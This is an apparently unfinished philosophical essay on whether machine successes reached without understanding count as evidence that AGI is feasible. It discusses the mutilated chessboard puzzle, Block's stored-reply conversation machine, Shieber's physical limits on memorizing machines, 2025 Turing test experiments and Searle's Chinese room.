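# Whether success at tasks that need no understanding is evidence that artificial general intelligence is feasible

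## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with intellectual abilities about as broad as a person's. People have disagreed since the early days of computers about whether anyone can build one, and much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the successes of machines that are not, or not obviously, AGI. Programs have beaten the best human players at chess. In November 2026 AI models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. A common reply to such successes is that a machine can do the task without any intelligence, so its success is no evidence that AGI is feasible. This reply combines a claim about the task, a claim about the machine and a claim about evidence, and people who accept one of them often assume the others follow.

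### One puzzle, two methods

In 1946 the philosopher Max Black asked whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. The puzzle has since become a standard exercise for both people and programs.

A program can test whether dominoes will cover the mutilated chessboard by trying every arrangement. It lays dominoes one at a time, each on the first free square. When it reaches a square that no domino fits, it takes back the last one and turns it the other way. When it runs out of arrangements, it prints "no". As Roitblat (2025) points out in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, even the intact board has more than 12 million complete tilings, so no person would solve the problem this way.

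The other way is to look at the colours. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 squares of each and cannot cover the board.

Both methods give the right answer, but someone who has seen the colour argument can also answer for 20 by 20 squares, or 1,000 by 1,000, with no further work. The search has to start again for each board, and it takes much longer on larger ones. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", conjectured in *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures* (1964) that the puzzle would be very difficult for programs that look for proofs. Dantchev and Riis, in *“Planar” tautologies, hard for Resolution*, later proved him right for resolution, a standard rule that combines two logical statements into a third. On a board of 2n by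 2n squares, any resolution proof needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed positive c, so its length grows exponentially with the side of the board. In *Apply All, Prove Once*, Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026) gave the puzzle to a standard solver, a program that takes a list of true-or-false conditions and either satisfies them all or proves that nothing can. At 20 by 20, its proof ran to more than 65 million clauses, each roughly one line.

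The contrast is a little less clear than it looks, though, because Bryant and colleagues also constructed proofs that scale past 1,000 by 1,000. Their method is to count the dominoes that stick out of each column into the next, weight each by 1 or 2 according to the colour of the square it starts on, and keep only the remainder when the total is divided by 3. The remainder is 2 after the first column, every later column preserves it, and the last column contradicts it. A machine can check such a proof line by line without any notion of colour. But the count restates the colour argument in arithmetic, and people, not a machine, thought of using it. Heule, Kiesl and Biere, in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, had already remarked that the abstraction behind the short argument is hard for automated reasoning to discover.

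### The argument in three premises

Suppose someone offers the searching program's "no" as a sign that AGI can be built. Written out in full, the reply is:

1. Some procedure does the task without intelligence.
2. The system in question used such a procedure.
3. Success by such a procedure is equally likely whether or not AGI is feasible.

Therefore the system's success is no evidence that AGI is feasible.

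Someone who denies premise 1 holds that the task can't be done without some intelligence in the process, at least with the time and memory available in the world. Someone who denies premise 2 holds that this particular machine used something better than a mindless procedure, whatever other methods might have worked. Someone who denies premise 3 can grant that the machine is mindless and still hold that such a success is more likely if AGI can be built than if it can't.

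Stated exactly, Premise 3 is the claim that the likelihood ratio is 1. The likelihood ratio of a result is the probability of the result if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds a person gave the hypothesis beforehand by this ratio gives the odds they should give it afterwards, so a ratio of 2 doubles the odds and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

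Premise 2 entails premise 1, because if the machine used a mindless procedure, then such a procedure exists. The two are still worth listing separately because they need very different evidence. Anyone can establish premise 1 by describing a mindless procedure that works, but establishing premise 2 requires facts about a particular machine. People tend to argue for premise 1, which is easier, and assume premise 2 without arguing for it.

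Roitblat addresses the same gap by examining the argument that a machine with general intelligence would pass the test, so a machine that passes has general intelligence. He calls this the fallacy of affirming the consequent, and compares it to naming the thief because the cookies are missing from the jar. His objection shows that success alone isn't proof of intelligence, but it doesn't establish premise 2, because success that doesn't reveal the machine's method also can't show that the machine succeeded without intelligence.

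### Mindless procedures, understanding and intelligence

A mindless procedure is a way of doing a task that involves no understanding or intelligence in whatever carries it out. Examples include the domino search and looking answers up in a list, as the philosopher Ned Block's famous imagined machine does when it converses using stored replies. The person who designed the procedure may well have been clever. Roitblat thinks this is the normal situation in AI. In his view, people choose the problem, the representation and the training data, the machine adjusts numbers, and onlookers then credit the machine with the whole achievement.

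Understanding is a grasp of what a task is about that lets its possessor handle new and altered cases. Ardila and Stanley's *Tilings* gives a good altered case of the chessboard problem, asking whether strips of one square by four can cover a 10 by 10 board. Merely memorising "count the black and white squares" doesn't help here, because there are 50 of each and every strip covers two of each. But somebody who sees why the counting worked can look for a better colouring. One such colouring uses four colours, and each strip covers an even number of squares of every colour. Each colour has 25 squares, which is odd, so the strips can't cover the board.

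Researchers test language models in a similar way. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes an experiment on six models from 2024, now long superseded. The models had to judge whether one sentence implied another, and the experimenters then reworded the second sentence without changing its meaning. On sentences from outside the training data, the models changed up to 58 percent of their verdicts, which a system that understood the sentences would have had no reason to do.

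For understanding, some authors also require that a system's words mean something to it, or that it have some experience. By this definition, a machine could handle every altered case anyone devised and still understand nothing. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, separates understanding from experience using Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is first-person experience. Access consciousness is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once, which a system might have without any experience.

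"Intelligence" is harder to define. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, suggest that researchers borrowed the word from ordinary speech, where it never had a settled meaning, and that rival definitions may be answers to different questions. The psychology of mental testing provides a usable definition by separating what people know from their capacity to acquire and use knowledge. People don't consider an adult unintelligent for being unable to answer questions about a subject they have never encountered. In this sense, intelligence is the capacity to learn and to solve unfamiliar problems, and understanding is the result of applying that capacity to a particular subject. General intelligence requires the ability to solve problems that are varied as well as numerous. Roitblat observes that a pocket calculator can solve a nearly infinite number of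 problems, but all of one type.

### Two senses of AGI and three of "feasible"

AGI in the performance sense is a machine that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks people can do, however it does them. OpenAI's charter uses a similar definition, referring to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a 2026 comment in *Nature* argues that the leading language models already meet reasonable standards of this kind. AGI in the mechanism sense is a machine whose general ability comes from the kind of internal process that counts as intelligence. Subasioglu and Subasioglu want to reserve the term for something like this, and they contrast it with mimicry. On their account, a system mimics a capacity when it reproduces the outward signs of the capacity without the mechanism that people ordinarily think it requires. They don't mean this as an insult, since a mimic may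 be the more useful machine.

An intelligent machine need not work the way a human mind does. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI does not "think" or "reason" like humans. Someone can agree with her and still hold that an alien process would count as intelligence. Outside philosophy, the meaning of "AGI" has also changed considerably. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* traces how the term, once used in technical papers, lost its old meaning. Subasioglu and Subasioglu cite a report that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defines AGI by a profit of $100 billion, without mentioning what the machine can do.

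"Feasible" means able to be built, but the claim can be weaker or stronger. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is physically possible if the laws of nature and the available matter and time allow it. In the strongest sense, it is achievable with known methods and resources, which is what investors and governments usually want to know. Block's conversing machine is logically possible but far too big to be physically possible. Roitblat thinks that general intelligence may well be achievable, but only through inventions that nobody has yet made, so he doubts only that it is feasible with known methods. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go much further and call AGI impossible because, they argue, nobody can obtain the models it would require, even if a computer could run them.

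Whether a success is evidence that AGI is feasible can depend on which sense of "AGI" is meant. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge obtained a proof from Anthropic's models in the form of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Suppose, for illustration, that the models found it by mindless search. In the performance sense, AGI is a machine that can do this task and enough others, so how the models found the proof hardly matters. People prove theorems by thinking, and a machine now does it at the highest level using a known method. Premise 3 is therefore difficult to defend if "feasible" means achievable with known methods. In the mechanism sense, premise 3 seems much easier to defend, because the search would not have involved the process at issue. If "feasible" means only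 logically possible, the proof makes little difference in either sense of AGI, since few people thought AGI was logically impossible to begin with.

### Three claims that people run together

There are three separate claims here: that something can do this task without understanding, that this system did it without understanding, and that nobody who does it needs understanding. The first is about the task, the second is about one system, and the third is about every solver, including people. The first two are close to premises 1 and 2. The third is not part of the argument, but people often assume it when they decide that the task never required any intelligence from the people who used to do it.

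The chessboard problem shows how the three differ. The search shows that a solver can do without understanding. It doesn't show how another program arrived at the answer "no". That program may have searched, found the colour argument, or repeated an answer from its training text. A person with a pencil and one evening does need to understand something, unless they have been told the answer, because the search is too long to do by hand.

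The argument has the same structure for language and mathematics. Nouha Dziri, a language-model researcher whom Ananya interviewed, worked on a study in which models of that period often failed questions about AI-generated text. She found this paradoxical because for humans "understanding is a prerequisite for the ability to generate the correct text." De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, write that for most of history nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. A machine can check a fully formal proof without grasping those ideas, because the proof spells out every inference. But this doesn't show whether the models that found the Riemann proof grasped anything.

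In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) make a related complaint that is easy to mistake for the three-premise argument. They deny that OpenAI's release of 722 machine-written manuscripts in October was a leap in machine reasoning, but their main objection is that a theorem enters mathematics only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it. Someone could accept that objection and still expect AGI within a year.

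### Who relies on the argument and who rejects it

Commentators who doubt that recent results in mathematics point to anything larger regularly make this argument. The astrophysicist Adam Frank gave a clear version in October 2026, a few days after OpenAI had published several hundred results. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, Frank (2026) calls the work an achievement, "full stop", and then compares mathematics to chess. He argues that both run on formal rules, so machines that are good at applying such rules step by step were always going to succeed at mathematics. The rest of science, he argues, depends on experiment and on living in a messy physical world, and he concludes that the proofs do not put anyone near superintelligence. He disputes the claim that superintelligence is close, which is narrower than the claim that it is possible.

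Those who reject the argument for present systems mostly dispute premise 2. Aaronson does so with a joke in his title, which has "stochastic parrots", a dismissive 2021 name for language models, proving the most famous conjecture in number theory. Masley, writing in September 2026, argues at length that human thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness, that where they do, they depend on access consciousness, and that current models can replicate the relevant parts of it. He does not claim that the models have experiences.

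## A machine that converses from a list of stored replies

A program that tries out tilings of a chessboard does one narrow task, and few people object to calling it mindless. A conversation can turn to any subject, so it is harder to see how a machine could keep one up without understanding anything. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and has to say which is the person. The machine passes if judges do no better than chance over many trials. Turing regarded passing as enough to credit a machine with thinking, but he didn't require it, since a machine might think differently from a person and be identified for that reason. He predicted that by the end of the century an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance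 of choosing correctly after five minutes of questioning.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, divides philosophers into those who think intelligence is like a cold and those who think it is like fluency in Italian. A boy can fake a cold to stay home from school, because a real cold requires a germ as well as the symptoms. Nobody can fake fluent Italian through an hour of conversation, because being fluent just means being able to talk that way.

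In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that whether behavior is intelligent depends on how it is produced. He first objects that human judges of machine intelligence are unreliable, citing ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to play a psychiatrist. ELIZA scans each message for key words, which Weizenbaum had ranked, and picks a stock reply for the highest-ranking one. Somebody who types that their father is afraid of everybody gets a question about fathers, because "father" ranks above "everybody". The program also saves sentences containing "my" to bring up later when a message has no key word. It took only about two hundred lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block thinks it silly to let the question of whether a machine is intelligent depend on how gullible its judges are. Judges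 can also reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like.

So he drops the judge and grants, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define a "sensible" reply without referring to intelligence. He then argues against the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. To refute it, he needs an example of something that has this capacity but isn't intelligent.

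### How the machine works

The number of different sequences of sentences a person could type in an hour is very large but finite, because a typist can press only so many keys in that time. Some of these sequences read as conversations in which at least one side's contributions make sense. (If the opening line is a request to talk nonsense, a nonsensical reply makes sense.) Block calls these the sensible strings and imagines a large, clever and well-funded team writing them all down. To make the replies convincing, the team would have to settle on a personality, and he suggests his Aunt Bertha, brought to the keyboard by a nephew to answer silly questions.

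The machine's part is simple:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the strings on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

The conversation continues this way until the hour is up. In a variant, the team arranges the replies as a tree. Under each possible opening sentence they write one reply, under each reply they write everything the judge might say next, and so on. The machine then only has to follow the branches. The tree avoids a lot of duplication but is no more intelligent than the list. Shieber notes that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched such a device before Block, in 1956, with a "dictionary" of responses to every possible stimulus.

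If the team has done its job, the machine replies sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He argues that this isn't prejudice in favour of human brains. He would still call Martians intelligent if they wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, even if psychologists found that their minds ran on quite different mechanisms. His doctrine excludes at least one kind of process, very simple operations on an enormous memory, but doesn't specify the right kind. He also thinks the example extends beyond typing, because a robot's senses could deliver only a finite number of distinguishable signals in a lifetime, so in principle a team could write a list for those too.

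### Whose intelligence it is

Block says of the machine that "all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers". If it makes a clever pun, some member of the team, say Jones, thought of that pun for that conversation and put it on the list. The others might say that Jones is clever.

He supports this with the story of a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, using a method from a comic book. The man plays second against one grandmaster and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Shieber points out that computer scientists know this trick as the "mafia fraud", in which an impostor proves a false identity by passing every question on to the real person and every answer back. A two-way radio is a simpler case. It gives sensible replies to whatever anyone says into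 it, but nobody credits the radio with them. However, the person at the far end of the radio hears the question, while the people who wrote the list never hear the judge, so the machine, unlike the radio, does have the capacity to reply.

An obvious objection is that people design every machine, so the argument would prove that no machine could ever be intelligent. Block replies that he does not assume that being designed by people rules out intelligence. People who build an intelligent machine will presumably give it general ways of learning and solving problems, and the intelligence it shows in using them will be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents had a lot to do with it. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, adds the case of a game-playing program that finds a forced win that nobody wrote down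 beforehand and that its programmer could never have seen.

Block qualifies his own argument in a footnote. If the same machine came together by cosmic accident, with no authors, it would be just as unintelligent. It is therefore mindless because its processing is so elementary, not because its intelligence is borrowed. The fact that people wrote its replies explains only why it looks intelligent. Block admits that he can't say much about what the missing "richness" consists of.

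Roitblat's complaint that people do most of the work in AI resembles Block's. He calls language models' dependence on people "anthropogenic debt", and lists seventeen human contributions, from the number of layers in the network to the wording of the prompt, and only one by the machine, gradient descent (many small changes to its parameters, each reducing the error). One of his examples is a 2024 study in which Goh and colleagues compared a language model's medical diagnoses with those of physicians, some of whom could also use the model. The researchers had spent a lot of time refining the prompt for the model working alone, while the physicians wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat credits the difference in results to the people who wrote the better prompt.

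But these models depend on people in a different way from the machine in Block's story, whose programmers thought of every reply. Almost nothing on Roitblat's list is a reply, and by Block's own standard, a builder who equips a machine to learn has not thereby done its thinking for it. The exception is the training data, which contains sentences that people thought of. A model that only repeated them would be like Block's machine, and whether models do that depends on what they store. Roitblat makes a better point when he says that a general intelligence would have to handle the problems people now solve for the machine, such as deciding how to frame a task. That is a reason to think such a model falls short of AGI, but it doesn't show that the model does its own share of the work mindlessly.

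All of this assumes that the list machine behaves faultlessly and that only its inside is wrong. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disagrees. He holds that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, so the example actually supports a version of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he says that as far as psychology goes, there may be chaos inside. Block concedes that a machine with last year's list can't discuss this morning's news. He answers that an intelligent castaway couldn't either, so the team could write the part of a Robinson Crusoe who has missed the last twenty-five years. But even Crusoe can say whether it is raining, while the machine's replies were all written before the rain began. The computer scientist Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, mentions a similar objection by Savova and Peshkin,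 who argue that good replies depend on the natural, social and cultural surroundings and that nobody can fix them in advance. If that is right, the machine doesn't do everything that people do when they talk, though it could still manage the small talk between strangers that makes up most of many Turing tests.

### Whether anyone could build it

Block himself estimates how large the list would be. He starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and colleagues that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense, and he allows a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, strings, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

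Shieber turned the question round and calculated how long a conversation the largest possible store could cover. Every extra bit of information in a conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so the longest one that a store can cover, measured in bits, is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the store's capacity. Written English carries about one bit per character, or five bits a word. At 200 spoken words a minute that makes 16.7 bits a second. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, therefore uses the formula

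t = log₂(αr³) / β

where t is the length of the conversation in seconds, r is the radius of the store, αr³ is the number of bits it holds and β is 16.7 bits a second. For the density he assumes one bit in every cube about 10^-35 metres on a side, the scale below which storing anything would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. For the radius he uses half the distance that light has travelled since the Big Bang. The store then holds about 5 × 10^183 bits. The logarithm of that is 610, and 610 divided by 16.7 is 36.6 seconds. If the universe were ten times as old, the machine could talk for about half a second longer.

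Even this is too generous, because a reply has to travel from wherever the machine keeps it. If a signal needs to make just one trip from the edge of the store to the centre before the conversation ends, the radius in light-seconds can't be greater than the length of the conversation in seconds. The two are equal at 27.1. This also takes the age of the universe out of the calculation, which Shieber counts as removing his last contingent assumption. Smaller stores do only slightly worse until the density becomes realistic:

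| Store | Density | Seconds of speech | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The universe, ignoring signal time | Physical maximum | 36.6 | 122 |
| 27 light-seconds in radius | Physical maximum | 27.1 | 90 |
| The size of the Earth | Physical maximum | 25.2 | 84 |
| One mile in radius | Physical maximum | 23.1 | 77 |
| One mile in radius | A terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 | 19 |

The last column, calculated from the speaking rate Shieber uses, is more useful because people type more slowly than they talk. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he gives the limit as "no more than a few seconds, which is no Turing Test at all".

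These figures aren't exact. The tree branches only on what the judge says, so it would be fair to count only the judge's words and let the whole conversation run about twice as long. On the other hand, one bit per character is an average for ordinary English, and a judge is free to type something odd. McDermott counts the messages of up to 500 characters that a judge could make from the 10,000 commonest words, with a few invented words and some punctuation. He gets about 10^367 of them. For an interview of roughly fifty exchanges he puts the whole tree at about 10^17,500 nodes. (Exactly fifty would give 10^18,350, though at this size nobody need care.)

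Block resists in two ways. First, he supposes that matter is infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes might fit inside a head and creatures the size of electrons might do the writing. Shieber answers that this conflicts with current physics. Work on quantum gravity implies that a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely matter divides, and applying that limit reduces the 27 seconds to 18. Second, Block suggests making the task smaller. The team could restrict the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English. Since real people get bored, misread things and ramble, it could also aim for a machine that converses no better than that, using a modest number of trees and some of ELIZA's tricks. Block admits that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion, but he suspects they might postpone it long enough.

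McDermott doesn't believe that programming tricks could make the list of replies small enough while keeping the program trivial. He gives the example of a judge who says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A complete tree needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. A programmer can merge those branches by storing the name in a memory slot, but this barely reduces a number as large as 10^17,500. To reduce it much further, the programmer would have to work out how people follow a topic, what their sentences mean and what they can infer. That work is AI research, and the resulting program would no longer be obviously trivial.

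### What could replace the list

Levesque describes an arithmetic version of Block's machine. A person who can't add sits in a room with a book, Book A, and people outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on down twenty levels. The person goes to the chapter for the first number, the section for the second, and so on until they find the sum printed on the page. Everyone will agree that the person isn't adding. But Book A needs 10^200 entries, so it can't exist. A book with 10^20 of the answers, about as many as anybody could store when Levesque was writing, would have practically no chance of containing the right one.

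Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits and instructions for working through the columns from the right and carrying. Somebody who memorises it can give the right sum for every list they receive, and Levesque says that such a person has learned to add. He also claims that no possible book gives the right sums without addition, because once a complete list of sums is ruled out, the reader has to take the numbers apart, combine the pieces and put the results together, which is what adding is. Since conversation is far more complicated than adding a column of figures, he finds it "ludicrous" to suppose that anyone could fake a conversation.

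Levesque is persuasive about sums, but his step to conversation is weaker than he makes it look. He can count any workable procedure as addition because addition is a family of procedures, but nobody has shown that understanding is one too. The program that searches for domino tilings is short and works on boards of every size, yet it represents nothing about colours. Levesque also concedes that the man with the pamphlet may never have heard of addition and may not realise he is doing it. If understanding has to carry over to altered cases, it isn't clear that the man has it, because someone else might have to add a page for him when the lists get longer.

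What the example does establish is that a feasible machine has to work most of its answers out. Several people have proposed to build this into the definition of intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon said that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. Dowe and Hájek, whom McDermott cites, would require a candidate for the Turing test to hold its information about the world in compressed form. The most explicit version is a measure from Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*. He defines a system's intelligence density as

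log N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length of its full description, including any stored data. Outputs are independent if neither helps to predict the other. For a Block machine that covers conversations of a hundred words from a vocabulary of 10,000, N is 10^400 and C is about 10^403 bits, so the density is about 10^-400. A method of multiplication has a fixed length and gives answers without end, so its density grows without limit as the numbers get longer. Choi says that a system of this second sort "knows" its subject and that a table memorises.

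Choi's measure separates the two cases cleanly, but it also has some strange results. An electronic circuit that adds numbers of a certain length needs about twice the hardware for numbers twice as long, so by his definition it doesn't know how to add, though it gives the same answers as a program that does. Choi accepts this. Neither N nor C depends on time, so a short program that would take longer than the age of the universe to finish can also score as well as a quick one.

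Block had replied to the Newell and Simon version in 1981. He pointed out that anyone who adds a condition about storage or search has conceded his main point, since that is a condition on what goes on inside the system. He also asked whether a system must avoid the explosion altogether or only delay it for long enough. People may only delay it, in which case the stricter condition would rule them out too. And he doubted that compactness was enough, because he thought a machine that computed the movements of every particle in someone's body would not be thinking either.

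### Where the list would come from

Most people who hear of Block's machine agree that it is mindless. McDermott asks them to think about how such a list could come to exist.

The first case is a list of replies written by people. McDermott imagines a hidden actor who plays Aunt Bertha and answers the judge live, which is plainly cheating. Next he imagines a crowd of actors who record a reply to every possible next message, so that the judge always hears a recording made a moment earlier. The actors then work two messages ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole hour in advance. McDermott finds no point in this progression at which the judge stops talking to actors, so he disqualifies any list that people wrote. Block would agree that the intelligence belongs to the people who wrote the list.

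Suppose a compiler writes Block's table, starting from an intelligent program that models Aunt Bertha, if such a program is possible. The program reads a message, updates its store of beliefs, replies, and starts again. Since the conversation lasts an hour and the number of possible messages is finite, the compiler could replace this loop with an enormous set of branches, one for each message, and work out every reply ahead of time. Once it has done this for every exchange that fits into the hour, the result is Block's table. Compilers often make small changes of this kind to speed programs up, and none of them alters what the program does. McDermott therefore asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent. If there is no such step, the table is still a mind, optimised into an odd form and limited to an hour of conversation.

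McDermott's argument is ingenious, but it seems to prove less than he thinks. To work out the replies in advance, the compiler has to run Aunt Bertha's reactions to every message anyone could send her, so the thinking happens before the judge sits down. McDermott calls the transformation "perfectly mindless", but he refused to let the actors' recordings count as the machine's own, and it is hard to see why a program's recordings should count when theirs don't. Block can say that the table is a recording in both cases.

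Whether such a machine counts as intelligent hardly matters to the question of evidence. If people wrote the list, the machine's replies are evidence of their intelligence. If a program wrote it, somebody has already built a program that can hold any conversation, which is a much more important success than the list's. The list would have no intelligence anywhere in its history only if it appeared by accident, and nobody expects that to happen.

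### Why logical possibility isn't enough

Block says that his argument requires only that the machine, with its 10^1500 strings, be logically possible. He is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a coherent counterexample defeats a definition even if nobody could build it. He also considers whether his opponents might mean a law of psychology instead. He answers that the machine would at most break laws of physics, so it could exist in a world with different physics and the same human psychology, where the psychological law would be false.

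The stored-reply machine is a good objection to a definition of thinking, as Shieber grants, but Turing may never have offered a definition. Copeland and Proudfoot, whom McDermott discusses, find no sign in Turing's writings that he claimed more than that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the test thinks. An imaginary machine can't refute that claim, because the claim covers only the actual world.

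Block's example is even less useful for dismissing a real success. Suppose a machine passes the test, and a sceptic says it may have been looking up its replies. Before the test, the probability that the machine contained a complete list of replies was zero for all practical purposes. Such a list would explain the pass, since a machine that had one could hardly fail, but a result can't raise the probability of something that couldn't have happened. So the example supports premise 1 only if "some procedure" includes procedures that nobody could carry out, and it gives no support to premise 2, the claim that the system in question used a mindless procedure.

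Shieber goes further and argues that a series of passes is positive evidence that a machine isn't using a list. He compares it to throwing a hundred darts at random at a board that is partly red. If three quarters of them land on red, it is very unlikely that less than half the board is red. Similarly, if a machine could reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing so in three quarters of k conversations drawn at random would be below e^(-k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and 1 in 10^27 for a thousand. A list needs little memory to cover only the conversations a judge tries, but the memory needed to cover half of all possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Judges can therefore learn something about the inside of a machine by talking to it, provided that nobody can predict their questions. Shieber warns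 that readers of a transcript don't have the same assurance, because only the judge knows whether someone arranged the questions beforehand.

### The tests of 2025

When McDermott wrote in 2013, no program had come close to passing the Turing test. Judges in the best-known contest, for the Loebner Prize, usually had five minutes and were told not to probe too hard, but they could still easily tell that the entries were programs.

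*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a 2025 paper by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego, reports two randomised experiments, one with students at their university and one with paid participants online. They registered their plans in advance. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system simultaneously for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the actual person. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 percent of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. Both models had instructions to play a young, rather introverted person who knew internet slang. Without those instructions, each model was picked less than 40 percent of the time. Judges picked GPT-4o, also without the instructions, 21 percent of the time, and ELIZA,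 a program by then about sixty years old, 23 percent of the time.

Shieber's reasoning gives a definite result for one of these models, LLaMa-3.1-405B. Its 405 billion parameters take up about 6.5 trillion bits at the usual 16 bits each. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 43, so at five bits a word, a complete list of that size would cover conversations of eight or nine words, while five minutes of typing may produce a hundred or more. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4.5, but a store a million times larger than LLaMa's would add only four words, so these models were not looking up whole conversations.

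A machine that stores only a partial list of replies is harder to rule out. Shieber's dartboard depends on judges who choose unpredictably among all possible conversations, but people who have just met tend to ask each other where they are from and what they are studying. A machine could store good answers to the most common questions and use general patterns for the rest. ELIZA works more or less this way, and its 23 percent, not very far below the 30 percent Turing predicted, gives some idea of how well simple tricks work on judges who have five minutes. A language model might use much better patterns than ELIZA's and store many more phrases without understanding what it was talking about.

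The effect of the character also makes it harder to treat the result as a measure of intelligence. The instructions told GPT-4.5 how to sound and contained no answers to the judges' questions, yet they roughly doubled its score. Roitblat could fairly call that a human contribution, and Block could add that judges who choose a program over real people almost three times out of four are responding to something other than intelligence. But neither point shows that the models work from a list of stored replies. Premise 2 is false of these models if "mindless procedure" means a complete list of stored replies, but the tests don't settle the matter if it means any procedure without understanding that fits on a few disks.

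## Whether a process can understand if none of its steps does

A machine small enough to build has to work out most of its answers, so a sceptic can't show that it is mindless by comparing it to a list of stored answers. The sceptic might instead point out that anybody could carry out each of the machine's operations without knowing what the task was about, and conclude that the whole process involves no understanding.

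By this test, every computer program is mindless. Turing built his theory of computation out of steps that a person could follow without insight. In 1948 he described a "paper machine", a chess program written in English for somebody to carry out by hand. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out, that person need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols stand for moves. If mechanical steps were enough to make a procedure mindless, premise 1 would be true of every task a computer does, and nobody would need to examine the task. The test also doesn't distinguish the two methods for the mutilated chessboard, because a program can count colours by steps as mechanical as those of the search.

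### The mill and the room

This way of arguing predates computers. In the *Monadology* (1714), the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts. He accepted that his argument also applies to brains, since they have parts too. Anyone who believes that brains do the thinking can't use the mill against computers without explaining why brains are an exception.

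"The Game", a 1961 Soviet story by Anatoly Mickevich, replaced the mill's parts with people. Fourteen hundred mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, each doing a little binary arithmetic and passing the result to a neighbour. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) replaced the crowd with one person, himself. He was disputing some people's claim that a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories, literally understood them. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could do the same because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

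Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of instructions in English. The instructions tell him how to match the symbols by their shapes and which symbols to hand back. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he hands back answers. In time he gets so good at following the instructions, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word. The argument is:

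1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs the program understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run any such program without understanding Chinese.

Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

In 1984 he gave a more general version, which uses the room to support its third premise:

1. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they work on symbols by shape alone.
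2. Minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things.
3. Working on symbols by shape alone is not enough for content.

Therefore running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Searle's argument is better than the mill argument because he carries out the whole program himself, rather than inspecting each step and finding no understanding in it. He can understand languages, so he ought to notice if he had begun to understand this one.

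### Whether Searle is the one to ask

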